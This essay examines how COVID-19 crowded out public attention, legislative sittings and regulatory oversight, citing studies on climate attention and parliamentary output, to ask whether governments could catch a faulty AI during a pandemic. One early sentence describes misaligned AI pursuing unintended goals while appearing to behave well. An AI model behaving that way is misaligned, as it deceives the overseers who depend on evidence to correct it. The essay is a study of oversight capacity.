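# How COVID-19 crowded out regulation and lawmaking, and what that implies for overseeing AI

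## How governments ration attention, and what a crisis does to it

Governments can deal with only a few large problems at a time. A crisis takes attention, working hours and staff away from other matters, an effect called crowding out. COVID-19 was a severe case, because between 2020 and 2022 it took up an unusually large share of what ministers, legislators and regulators could do. The record of those years bears on whether a government would have anyone free to notice and correct a dangerous AI system during a pandemic, either a natural one or one caused by a pathogen that people deliberately made or modified.

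A misaligned AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, sometimes while appearing to behave well. Correcting it requires evidence of the fault. If the developer will not act, it also requires officials with the legal power and the time to order changes and check that they are made. In a pandemic, many of those officials would answer to the ministers and legislators handling the emergency.

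Chinese health officials reported a cluster of respiratory infections in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international public health emergency on 30 January 2020 and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. The first mass vaccination campaigns began in December 2020, and the Omicron variant caused a new wave of infections in the winter of 2021–22. The WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023.

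### How the public loses interest

The classic account of why public interest in a problem rises and then fades comes from the American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. Downs called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. *Pre-problem.* A bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but few other people notice. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be once the public takes an interest.
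2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Often after some dramatic event, the public suddenly becomes aware of the problem and expects society to fix it fairly quickly.
3. *Realising the cost.* People gradually learn that a solution would be expensive, and that large groups benefit from the arrangements behind the problem and would have to give something up.
4. *Gradual decline of interest.* Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and others get bored.
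5. *Post-problem.* The issue sits in a long limbo, with occasional revivals.

In Downs's account, crowding out happens at the fourth stage, when people are already losing interest in the older issue. By then, he wrote, some other issue is usually reaching its own moment of alarmed discovery, and it draws more attention because it is new. A pandemic could be more disruptive, since it could arrive while interest in another issue was still at its height and before anyone had legislated.

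An issue that peaked before a crisis may already have an agency working on it, while one that the crisis interrupts at its peak may have only a draft bill. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested Downs's idea on American data, found that organisational activity in government peaks when public concern is greatest or just after. Downs had observed that the agencies and programmes created in such a period almost always survive the loss of interest. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was set up early in the "War on Poverty" and was still running after poverty had faded as a central public issue.

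Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not intrinsically exciting. Much ordinary regulation deals with problems like these. COVID-19 fits the description badly because the risk of infection and the restrictions on daily life reached almost everyone. There was therefore less reason to expect boredom to free up attention quickly. In *During Disaster*, the political scientists DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) found that the disease still dominated the agenda of the US Congress in the third quarter of 2020, when their data ended.

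### What leaders do with too much information

Downs was writing about the public's attention, while Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, write about that of governments. Their starting point is that policymakers are rarely short of information. Agencies, lobbyists, think tanks and constituents supply far more than anyone can use, so the hard part is choosing which problem to work on. An individual can hold only a few things in mind at once and has to take problems more or less in turn. Delegating helps cabinets and legislatures, but their leaders face the same limit.

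Every problem that leaders take up uses some agenda space, the limited number of matters a legislature or executive can actively handle in a given period. No fixed level of seriousness therefore guarantees a response, and the same warning may lead to action at a quiet time but not at a busy one. Jones and Baumgartner stress that leaders do not rank problems this way on purpose. A problem can be neglected without anyone deciding that it is unimportant, so there may be no decision to object to.

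Issues that leaders ignore pass to communities of specialist officials, committees and interest groups, who carry on under existing law and make small adjustments. Large changes need the president, Congress or the courts. The theory therefore predicts that in a crisis routine work continues for a while, but new laws and powers wait. In a later essay, *Policymaking in times of crisis*, Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025) add that the lower-level officials left in charge may lack the authority to make important decisions, which are occasionally necessary. This seems especially relevant to AI. A regulator who found a new kind of fault in an AI system, with no procedure written for it, could easily lack the authority to act.

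Problems also build up while governments neglect them. In one of Jones and Baumgartner's illustrations, policymakers busy with the fairness of the tax system miss a decline in public health infrastructure, and by the time they turn to public health, the management of public lands has begun to worsen. When governments do respond, they have to make large corrections, and they often overshoot. Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, in which long stretches of stability are broken by bursts of change. It is clumsy but tolerable if the neglected problem can still be repaired late. If a decision about AI would be hard to reverse, responding late might not help.

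*Volatility in the Issue Attention Economy* (Camargo, Hale and colleagues, 2018) offers a way to measure how limited the agenda is in practice, using opinion polls that ask people to name the most important issue facing their country. If *p* is the share of attention going to each issue, the entropy of the distribution is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, and the "effective number of issues" is N = 2^H. N is 1 when one issue takes all the attention, and 10 when ten issues have a tenth each. If one of those ten rises to 55% and the other nine fall to 5% each, N drops to about 5.3, even though all ten are still on the list.

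In British polls, the effective number of issues rose from around 9 in 1993 to 11 or 12 in 2015. In Germany it rose from about 9 in 2010 to about 12 in 2014, then fell steeply in 2015 when migration became the dominant issue. Capacity is limited, but it varies, and a single issue can reduce it quickly. Because the measure uses shares that must add up to one, a gain for one issue lowers the shares of the others, even if people think about them as much as before. Testing whether attention is a finite pool, and whether worry is another, therefore requires different evidence.

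Some evidence suggests that leaders don't simply set aside other business in a crisis. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont summarise a study of more than 21 years of Israeli cabinet meetings, spanning three national crises, which found that prime ministers rarely changed the agenda at the last minute. The study attributes this to coalition politics, because the parties had negotiated the agenda and the prime minister could not freely change it. This limits the theory, though an item can stay on a cabinet's agenda and still get little attention. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont also wonder whether policymaking in a crisis differs much from ordinary policymaking. Leaders neglect most issues in any year, and on that view a pandemic adds to the number they neglect.

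### When a crisis helps another cause

Downs and Jones and Baumgartner give reasons to expect other causes to lose out when a crisis hits, but the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 account of policymaking allows for some of them to succeed. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon saw three streams running through government more or less independently: problems that catch people's attention, proposals that specialists have been working on, and the political mood and motives of those in power. Major change becomes possible when the three come together for a short period, called a policy window. Most windows close before anyone uses them.

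Kingdon also assumed that attention is scarce and jumps from one problem to the next, but in his account proposals take years to mature. Specialists circulate them, estimate their costs and soften them until colleagues and politicians can accept them. The proposals often exist before anyone has found a problem for them to solve, and their advocates wait for an event, such as a crisis, to attach them to. This is easier in the United States because legislators can add measures they favour to bills that are already advancing.

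Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, cite research showing that COVID-19 forced health-care bureaucracies to coordinate more closely on drug addiction treatment, and that reformers used this coordination to change the services on offer. DeLeo and colleagues count eleven US federal laws responding to COVID-19 by the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package, and conclude that the pandemic had clearly opened a policy window. They expected a long crisis to open several windows, whereas an earthquake or a plane crash might open only one.

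All eleven laws that passed during the American window dealt with economic relief, testing and care, or looser rules for existing programmes. None tried to change institutions to prevent a similar crisis. If pandemic prevention could not get through during a pandemic, a reform on another subject would need an unusually good connection to the emergency and a proposal that was already finished. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) restates Kingdon's view that the strongest proposals are well thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. Few people have time to produce such a proposal during an emergency.

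Kingdon's exception also applies mainly to new laws and programmes. A window helps people who want to introduce them, but it does little for an overdue inspection or an unread incident report, because those have no advocate waiting with a proposal. A pandemic could in principle speed up an AI bill while weakening the day-to-day supervision of AI companies.

### Four ways oversight can shrink

Oversight capacity means the people, powers, information and leadership time available to monitor and correct a technology. The theories above mostly concern leadership time. A pandemic can also reduce the other three, and distinguishing the causes of these losses is useful.

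Attention moves when decision-makers stop engaging with a matter, even if its staff and budget are untouched. *The hidden emotional labour behind ensuring the social value of research* describes how health researchers in Kenya saw policymakers' priorities shift almost exclusively to COVID-19. Staff diversion is the transfer of officials from their usual work to crisis work, as when English councils moved food safety officers to pandemic duties. Access loss occurs when officials cannot safely or legally reach the places they oversee. In March 2020, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration postponed most of its inspections of factories abroad. Enforcement relaxation is an agency's deliberate decision not to penalise certain violations for a time. That same month, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for lapses in routine pollution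 monitoring and reporting if COVID-19 had caused them.

These causes apply to AI to different degrees. An evaluator can run many tests on an AI model over a network, so infection risk and travel bans should matter less than they do for inspecting a slaughterhouse or a drug factory. A pandemic would take up ministers' time whatever the technology. Whether a government relaxes enforcement depends heavily on who holds office.

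In practice, shifts of attention and disruptions to legislative work occur together. DeLeo and colleagues report that between March and June 2020, Congress held three series of votes, all on COVID-19 legislation, and put off its other legislative business until late in the year. This looks like a shift of attention, but members were also working from home for most of that time. The House of Representatives voted in small alphabetical groups to limit infection, so votes that had taken five or fifteen minutes took several hours. A count of bills passed in 2020 would mix the two effects, and only the shift of attention would be sure to recur in a legislature that had learned to work remotely.

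### The missing comparison year

Even a large fall in activity does not prove crowding out. The loss due to the pandemic is the difference between what an agency did in 2020 and what it would have done that year with the same politics but no virus. Because nobody can observe the latter, analysts usually substitute the agency's activity in 2019, or an average of several earlier years, which can overstate or understate the loss.

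Suppose an agency carried out 1,000 inspections in 2018, 900 in 2019 and 700 in 2020. Using 2019 as the baseline, we would estimate that the pandemic reduced inspections by 200. But if budget cuts were already removing 100 a year, the agency would have done 800 without the pandemic, which therefore reduced inspections by only 100. If the government had instead planned to reverse the cuts in 2020, the reduction would be more than 200.

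In Britain, earlier political upheaval makes it hard to isolate COVID-19's effect on rulemaking. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont describe a study by Bevan and Greene of statutory instruments, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in existing Acts, from 1987 to 2022. Output fell steeply in nearly every policy area after the change of government in 2015 and the Brexit crisis that followed. Anyone who compared 2020 with the early 2010s would therefore blame COVID-19 for a decline that began years earlier. Comparing 2020 with 2019 is also unreliable, because Brexit had already reduced output by then and we can't know how fast it would have recovered. In the United States, a presidential election, a Supreme Court nomination and a national argument over race and policing also competed for space on the political agenda in 2020.

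Totals can hide a loss as well as exaggerate one. A count of all new regulations may rise in a pandemic year because it includes emergency rules, even as work on everything else falls. An annual count will also miss a bill's delay from April to November, and if a decision about AI is urgent, that seven-month delay could cause all of the harm.

Researchers can get better evidence by extending the earlier trend forward, comparing 2020 with the same point in previous electoral cycles, or comparing agencies that the pandemic burdened heavily with similar ones that it mostly spared. Direct records are better still, because a staffing log that shows how many inspectors an agency reassigned, and for how long, can identify the cause of a drop in inspections, while the total alone cannot. The log still doesn't show how many inspections those people would otherwise have done.

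## Public and media attention during COVID-19

Researchers can track public attention during the pandemic almost day by day because social media posts, news stories and survey answers are dated. Most research on the issues COVID-19 displaced from public attention is about climate change.

Climate change was a good test of whether the pandemic drew attention away from other problems. The psychologist Elke Weber had proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, and *There’s been a shift in how we think about climate change* recounts how the idea gained notice after the 2008 financial crisis, when concern about the climate seemed to give way to concern about the economy. Climate change was also unusually prominent when the virus arrived, after a year of school strikes inspired by the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg. The threat did not shrink in 2020, so a smaller threat could not explain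 any drop in discussion.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) separates two easily confused hypotheses. The finite pool of worry hypothesis holds that people have limited emotional resources, so someone who becomes frightened of a virus should become less worried about climate change. The finite pool of attention hypothesis holds that attending more to one threat means attending less to others. If only attention is finite, the same person should read and talk less about climate change but, when asked, report being as worried as before. Another theory, affect generalisation, holds that fear of one threat spreads to others, so worry about the climate should rise.

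### How far attention to climate change fell

The largest drop was on Facebook. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) uses counts of every link that American users shared between August 2019 and December 2020, and identifies those whose title or summary mentioned climate change or global warming. These made up a median of 0.25% of each day's links before 24 March 2020 and 0.05% from then until early August, a fall of 80%. The absolute number of climate links fell by a similar amount, so the drop was not just the result of people sharing more links about other subjects.

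Rauchfleisch, Siegen and Vogler (2021), in *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change*, estimated how much attention climate change would have received in Switzerland without the virus. They collected about a million articles from 34 news outlets, along with the tweets of nearly 300,000 Swiss users, and fitted a statistical model to the data from April 2019 to January 2020. They then projected the model forward to October 2020 and compared it with the actual numbers. Climate coverage was 46% lower than projected, or about 60 fewer articles a day, and climate tweets were 55% lower. Activists tried to tie their cause to the pandemic, with little success. Although 11% of climate tweets mentioned COVID-19, only 0.5% of COVID-19 tweets mentioned the climate.

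Both baselines were unusually high. The Swiss model was trained on ten months that included Thunberg's protests and a national election in which climate was a prominent issue, and the Facebook figures start in the same period. Some of the interest might therefore have faded anyway. But a gradual loss of interest would not explain a sudden drop in late March, so the timing is better evidence of the pandemic's effect than the exact percentages are.

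### Whether worry fell too

Sisco and colleagues tested both hypotheses on the same people. An early version of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), used about 15,000 survey responses from six cities in the United States, Italy and China, collected between December 2019 and August 2020. It also used another 5,000 responses from a representative American sample in April 2020, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to COVID-19 rose on Twitter and in the news, attention to climate change and terrorism fell. Attention to the economy and unemployment rose, as would be expected given the economic trouble the pandemic was causing.

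The supplementary tables to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* show that when daily COVID-19 cases rose, survey respondents thought slightly less about climate change but worried about it slightly more. Their worry about terrorism barely changed. In the American sample, each additional point of worry about COVID-19 was associated with about half a point more worry about climate change, after adjusting for party, ideology, age and other characteristics. Sisco and colleagues also found that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, that person's worry about climate change tended to rise too, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because some people are more anxious than others.

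A British survey supports the same conclusion. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of fairly strict lockdown. Respondents' ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became marginally more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19, although the two were almost level when the question was about the UK alone.

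Evensen and colleagues also looked at about 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months, while the survey found almost no change in belief. The surveys were 14 months apart, so concern could have risen during the protests and wildfires of late 2019 and then fallen back, leaving no net change. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because COVID-19 affected respondents' lives far more directly than those events did.

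The main evidence on the other side comes from Twitter. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, compared climate tweets from 2019 to 2021 with daily COVID-19 cases and deaths, controlling for factors such as media coverage and natural disasters. Higher case and death counts were associated with fewer climate tweets and with less fear and anger in those tweets. Smirnov and Hsieh concluded that worry is finite. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), the yearly number of climate tweets fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, even though Twitter had gained users.

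A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), extended the analysis to nearly 24 million climate change tweets from 2018 to 2022 and scored their emotional content with three word lists. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions in the tweets again declined when COVID-19 surged. The association was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

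### How surveys and tweets can both be right

The studies measured different things. Sisco and colleagues asked people how worried they were, Evensen and colleagues asked how serious they thought the problem was, and the Twitter studies counted emotional words in what people chose to post. Someone can stay worried about the climate for months without posting about it.

The emotional tone of tweets also depends on who is still tweeting. Suppose that in a normal week members of the public send 400 fearful climate tweets and organisations send 600 neutral ones. If a pandemic cuts the public's tweets to 100 while the organisations carry on as before, the fearful share falls from 40% to 14% (100 of 700), even though nobody has become less afraid of climate change.

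Surveys, by contrast, can overstate attention to climate change, because the question itself raises a subject that respondents may not have thought about for weeks. Spisak and colleagues point out that some respondents may also claim more concern than they feel because it seems the respectable answer. A survey can therefore show that people are still concerned when asked, but not that they would have raised the subject themselves. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, the share naming climate change fell from 5% in December 2019 to 2% by the following summer (University of Colorado Boulder, 2020).

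On balance, the evidence for a finite pool of attention is much stronger than the evidence for a finite pool of worry. But attention may affect worry over time. The University of Colorado Boulder also described experiments in which directing people's attention to a threat a few times, for a few seconds each, made it seem more severe. A long enough silence might therefore make a threat seem milder. Familiarity may protect against this, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's worries by 2020. People might not have had time to develop such a lasting worry about a newer subject, such as a recently discovered danger from AI.

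### How quickly attention came back

News coverage of climate change fell in the pandemic's first year and recovered in its second. The Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2021) tracked 127 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries. Coverage was 23% lower in 2020 than in 2019. In January 2021 it was 28% lower than in January 2020, but over the whole of 2021 it was 19% higher than in 2019 and the highest since the observatory's records began in 2004. Coverage in 2021 peaked in October and November, around the UN climate summit in Glasgow.

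The evidence from social media is more mixed. Facebook shares rebounded in the autumn of 2020, during record wildfires in the western United States, and then dropped again. *How global crises compete for our attention* (Repke, Callaghan and colleagues, 2024) examined 13.5 million tweets and found that attention fell substantially and then recovered towards its earlier level. A partial recovery during 2021 could be consistent with Smirnov and Hsieh's totals, which were lower in 2021 than in 2020, because the 2020 total includes more than two months from before the pandemic took hold.

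The recovery in news coverage did not last either. In early 2026 the environmental news outlet Grist reported that global climate coverage had fallen 38% since its 2021 peak, under pressure from other news, layoffs and American politics. The share of Americans who heard about global warming in the media at least once a week had fallen from 35% in 2022 to 17%. Yet Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's surveys on the subject, told Grist that the number of Americans worried about it had hardly changed. The pattern that appeared in 2020, in which attention fell but worry did not, therefore seems to have held for years, even without a pandemic to explain it.

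### The rise and fall of COVID-19 itself

Attention to COVID-19 also went through much of Downs's cycle. News coverage began in earnest around 18 January 2020 and surged in early March, according to *Global News Coverage Of Covid-19 Continues To Decline* by the GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide. At the peak on 22 March, more than half of all coverage mentioned the disease. This was the stage of alarmed discovery. In April 2020, Gallup found that 45% of Americans named COVID-19 as the country's most important problem, compared with 9% for the economy and 3% or less for most other problems. Later figures come from Gallup in April 2021, Gallup's *Coronavirus Ticks Up as Most Important U.S. Problem* (2021), and Political Wire's *Coronavirus Is No Longer a Top Issue for Americans* (2022).

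| Gallup poll | Americans naming COVID-19 as the top problem |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | 13% |
| April 2020 | 45% |
| March 2021 | 25% |
| April 2021 | 20% |
| June 2021 | 8% |
| July 2021 | 12% |
| Spring 2022 | 3% |

Public curiosity about COVID-19 faded quickly. *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared Wikipedia page views and Reddit comments with news volume and case numbers in four countries. Views and comments dropped sharply after an early peak, while cases and news coverage were still high. News coverage then declined too. Northeastern University's *Pandemic news coverage is falling, but cases keep rising* (2020) found that coverage across American states also surged in March and then slowly declined. This fits the fourth stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which public interest declines.

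Boredom was only one cause of the decline in attention. For *A topic among others* (2022), Harjuniemi interviewed 18 Finnish journalists about why they covered the pandemic less. They cited vaccines and a wish not to exaggerate the danger, as well as fatigue with the subject and competition from other stories. In the Gallup figures, the lows of June 2021 and spring 2022 both came when cases were falling, so Americans may have been responding sensibly to a smaller threat. A new problem also helped to push out the old one, as Downs expected. The GDELT Project's *Television News Coverage Of Covid-19 Continues To Decline* (2022) shows that television coverage of the pandemic dropped sharply when Russia invaded Ukraine.

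### A later shock

The conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel that began on 28 February 2026 allows a test of how a crisis competes for attention without infections or lockdowns. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026) studied 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky. It divided the year from September 2025 into four periods of about three months, two before the conflict, one starting when it broke out and one after that, and used a language model to sort the posts by subject.

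Among the roughly 849,000 users who were active throughout, the average share of reposts about the new conflict rose by 2.2 percentage points when it broke out. The share about Israel and Palestine, a closely related subject, rose by 0.3 points, while the share about politics other than the three conflicts the study tracked fell by 3.9 points. In the next period, the share about the new conflict fell by 1.7 points, but the share about other politics also fell, by another 0.5 points, as users turned to non-political posts. AI regulation would count as other politics under the study's categories.

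The absolute numbers are less discouraging, because users who reposted more about the new conflict also tended to repost more about existing topics. Part of the attention to the conflict therefore came from extra activity rather than from other topics. Total attention was limited but could grow, and subjects connected to the crisis did best, much as the economy had in 2020. Kalashi and colleagues did not measure worry, and they can't show that the conflict caused these changes. Non-political posts also gained share when the conflict broke out, so the conflict did not absorb all the share that other political topics lost.

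### Public attention and government action

When people pay less attention to a problem but remain concerned about it, the government faces less pressure to act, even though voters still want it to. In all three countries that Sisco and colleagues surveyed, people who were more worried about COVID-19 also supported climate policies more. A minister who wanted to pursue such a policy in 2020 might have had public support, but would have heard from the public less often.

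Public attention is only an indirect measure of what officials do, and the two can rise and fall at different times. In DeLeo and colleagues' data, COVID-19 still dominated Congress months after news coverage had begun to decline. Congress also passed the first comprehensive US climate law in 2022, after climate coverage had peaked. Even if a poll taken during a pandemic found voters as worried about AI as ever, it's possible that nobody in government had read the latest report of a dangerous fault in an AI system.

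## Legislatures: lost sittings, a narrower agenda and stalled bills

A bill can fail in a crisis without anyone voting against it. In most legislatures, a committee first hears witnesses and amends the text. The bill then needs a place on the timetable of the full chamber (the plenary, or "floor"), often in two houses. If it is unfinished when the session or the legislature's term ends, it usually lapses.

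A pandemic can take time away from every stage of lawmaking. The chamber sits on fewer days, and committees stop meeting, so fewer bills are ready for debate. Leaders give much of the remaining floor time to emergency bills. Officials who would have drafted other bills or negotiated amendments may be writing emergency rules instead. If the session ends before a bill's final vote, its sponsors have to start again.

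The lost sittings are mostly access loss, because it was dangerous to put several hundred people in one room. Giving the remaining time to emergency bills is crowding out in the strict sense. Reassigning drafters is staff diversion, which is hard to measure because parliamentary records list the bills that reached the chamber but not those that nobody had time to write.

### How many legislatures stopped working

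Only about one parliament in ten was operating normally at the end of April 2020, according to *Virtual Members* (Williamson 2020). Lex-Atlas: Covid-19, a project that compiled expert reports on national responses to the pandemic, found that 20 of 49 legislatures closed or suspended their work. Plenary debate decreased in 57% of countries, especially early in the pandemic. Committee proceedings decreased in 61%, even though committees moved online in more countries than full chambers did (67% against 46%).

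Other figures suggest less disruption. Gordon and Cheeseman (2021), in *Legislative leadership in the time of COVID-19*, tracked 65 legislatures from 1 March to 1 June 2020 and found that 52% sat regularly, 35% sat irregularly and 12% hardly sat or did not sit at all, although some of the last group were not due to meet.

These results are compatible, because a parliament can meet every week and still do much less than usual. Rayment and VandenBeukel report in *Pandemic Parliaments* that Canada's House of Commons held three in-person meetings between 24 March and 20 April 2020. From 28 April it met regularly, but only for two online question periods and one in-person sitting a week.

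The widest comparison of legislatures uses the ParlAct index. *Measuring Legislative Activity during the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2021) introduced the index and scored 152 national legislatures during the first wave. A follow-up covering 159 countries, *Should I Stay (Open) or Should I Close?*, found no relation between the severity of COVID-19 in a country and the limits on its legislature. Legislatures in democracies were relatively safe from closure, though those in frail democracies were at greater risk. In partly free countries, technology reduced the risk.

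Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, a member of the team behind the index, sees two dangers in the finding. He writes in the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Legislatures in the COVID-19 Crisis* that leaders may overreact out of fear or use a health risk as an excuse to silence parliament. Infection alone clearly doesn't explain which parliaments closed, but the finding doesn't prove that either of these things happened. Leaders who closed a parliament in March 2020 were responding to the epidemic they expected, and some countries may have had few cases because they imposed restrictions early.

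Procedural rules explain part of the difference. Nepal required its legislators to meet in person, so they could not meet online when the government did not recall parliament. Spain, Brazil, Norway and Finland changed their laws to allow remote sittings. A legislature that has already made this change should lose fewer sittings in a future pandemic, even if the pandemic takes up its members' attention.

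Gordon and Cheeseman also found that most of the legislatures with low scores had been weak before the pandemic. Almost a third of the 65 had no direct oversight of the government's initial response, but some of them would have done little to check the government in a normal year either.

### What the remaining time went to

*Parliamentary oversight of governments' response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chiru, 2023) reviewed almost 150 publications and found that many legislatures continued to make laws. The German Bundestag's law-making activity rose by 17% in the first year of the pandemic. The Danish parliament passed 62 bills between February and mid-June 2020, compared with 63 in the corresponding session of 2019.

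Of the 62 Danish bills, 25 related to COVID-19 and 37 to other subjects. Bills on other subjects had therefore fallen by 41%, even though parliament was passing as many laws as before. Lost sittings can't easily explain this drop, so it is one of the clearer signs of crowding out. The baseline is imperfect because Denmark held a general election in June 2019, and an approaching election can speed up or interrupt a parliament's work.

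Czech legislators proposed many more bills than before the pandemic, but half of them concerned the pandemic. Unless the total at least doubled, they proposed fewer bills on other subjects than before. Italy's parliament debated and adopted only three ordinary bills between February and mid-June 2020, down from ten in the same months of 2019, because it was busy amending the government's emergency decrees and converting them into law.

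Hungary's parliament, by exception, was more active during the first wave than before, mostly on matters unrelated to the pandemic, because it had given the government power to rule by decree and stayed out of managing the crisis. A legislature that delegates this much keeps time for other business but loses control over the emergency. Poland's ruling coalition drew criticism for using fast-moving pandemic legislation to make controversial changes to the electoral and criminal codes without proper debate. A crisis can therefore help an unrelated measure by reducing the scrutiny it receives.

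Many of the laws that did pass had less preparation. Denmark fast-tracked all of its COVID-19 bills. Czechia and Italy exempted pandemic rules from the usual assessment of likely effects, but still required one for ordinary legislation. Gordon and Cheeseman found that time pressure concentrated influence among party leaders, and that legislatures heard from a narrower group of experts, civil society groups and citizens. Such narrow consultation would be a particular problem for a technical bill, since most legislators would depend on outside experts to spot its mistakes.

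Records of speeches could in principle show which subjects lost time. In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort 8 million speeches from 28 European parliaments by subject for the ParlaCAP dataset. Health, the economy and government operations received the most attention, while culture, foreign trade and public lands received little. The researchers suggest that minor subjects may reach the floor only when more urgent pressures ease, but say this still needs rigorous testing. Their published breakdown combines 2017 to 2022, so it cannot show which subjects lost share in 2020.

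In *Evolution of the Political Agenda during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Valentinavičius, Briedienė and colleagues searched the transcripts of the Lithuanian parliament, the Seimas, month by month from January 2020 to January 2021. References to the pandemic surged in March 2020. References to human rights were unusually prominent in August, when members held a special session on the disputed election in neighbouring Belarus, so a second crisis could still get onto the agenda. The transcripts grew from about 196,000 words in March to 552,000 in June, so members were not short of speaking time. But the study counted only terms related to the pandemic and human rights, so it can't show which subjects got less attention.

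Local government seems to have been steadier. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 city council meetings in 115 Californian cities between 2015 and 2024. Public health's share of discussion jumped in March 2020, but the overall mix of subjects varied only modestly over the decade. Martin and Venugopal note that councils have limited control over what they discuss. Councils have to decide on budgets and planning applications even when they are preoccupied, whereas a national legislature can usually leave a new regulatory bill for another year.

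### New York's curtailed session

Both houses of New York's state legislature had passed 413 bills by late July 2020, the fewest in at least 25 years, according to *Tale of the Tape* (2020), an annual review by the New York Public Interest Research Group. The corresponding figure for 2021 was 892, according to the 2021 edition.

| 2020 | Session days planned | Session days held | Bills passed by Senate | Bills passed by Assembly |
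|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 11 | 11 | 108 | 65 |
| February | 11 | 11 | 129 | 95 |
| March | 15 | 14 | 75 | 38 |
| April | 7 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| May | 11 | 3 | 32 | 32 |
| June | 2 | 3 | 85 | 100 |
| July | 0 | 4 | 363 | 244 |

New York's legislature met on 46 days in 2020 instead of the planned 57, a loss of about a fifth, but the number of bills that passed both houses fell by much more. Most of the missing days came in April and May, when members would normally have been preparing bills for the end of the session, when many bills pass. In 2021, 461 of the 892 bills that passed both houses did so in the final week (NYPIRG, *The Legislature Wraps Up the 2021 Session*, 2021). The four days in July 2020 allowed for a similar but smaller rush.

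How large the loss looks depends on the baseline. NYPIRG's *Tale of the Tape* (2026) gives full-year totals back to 1995:

| Year | Bills passing both houses |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 641 |
| 2019 | 935 |
| 2020 | 414 |
| 2021 | 894 |
| 2022 | 1,010 |
| 2023 | 896 |
| 2024 | 805 |

Output in 2020 was 35% below 2018 and 56% below 2019. The better baseline is 2019, because Democrats took control of the Senate that year and have held both houses since, and NYPIRG credits one-party control with the higher totals. Totals in 2022 and 2024 were roughly twice as high as in 2020. Those were also election years and the second years of two-year sessions, so the timing of 2020 doesn't explain the drop.

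The timing also points to the pandemic, because the 2020 session was ahead of the 2021 session until the virus arrived. By the end of February 2020, the Assembly had passed 160 bills and the Senate 237, compared with 83 and 194 by the same point in 2021.

Some of the lost bills may have passed later. The houses approved 1,904 bills in 2021 and 2022 combined, about 200 more than in the following two years. Even if all the extra bills were left over from 2020, they would offset less than half of the shortfall of roughly 500.

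It is harder to say whether members lacked time, safe access or attention. In the first half of 2021, the pandemic continued and the Capitol was closed to the public, but members could vote without travelling to Albany, and output nearly returned to its 2019 level. This suggests that lost access and general disruption caused much of the fall in output in 2020. However, more than half of the 2021 bills passed in a single week in June, when public attention to COVID-19 had also fallen sharply, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of lost access and diverted attention.

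Bill counts also don't show how important the bills are. A bill that renames a bridge adds as much to the total as one that creates a regulator, and NYPIRG warns readers not to treat the numbers as a measure of the legislature's effectiveness.

### Hearings and laws in the US Congress

Congress also supervises the executive, partly through hearings at which officials have to answer questions. In *Congress in Crisis*, Froseth (2021) searched congressional records for words associated with oversight and found about 37 oversight hearings a month from the start of 2019 until February 2020. The average was 34 from then until the end of July, even though Congress extended its recess in April and May for health reasons.

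The drop after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 was much larger. Oversight hearings fell from more than 50 a month to 38, although there were no stay-at-home orders. Froseth attributes this to the attacks uniting the country behind the president, which left members with little to gain from questioning the government. COVID-19 was divisive from early on, and Democrats controlled the House while a Republican was president. On this account, the amount of oversight in a crisis depends partly on whether the opposition sees an advantage in it. The explanation is plausible but far from established, because there are only two crises to compare.

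Between January and April 2021 the average fell to 27 hearings a month, about five of them on the pandemic. By then one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, which tends to reduce oversight. The average was 21 in 2017 and 2018, when one party also controlled both, so the 2021 figures are not clear evidence that COVID-19 reduced the number of hearings.

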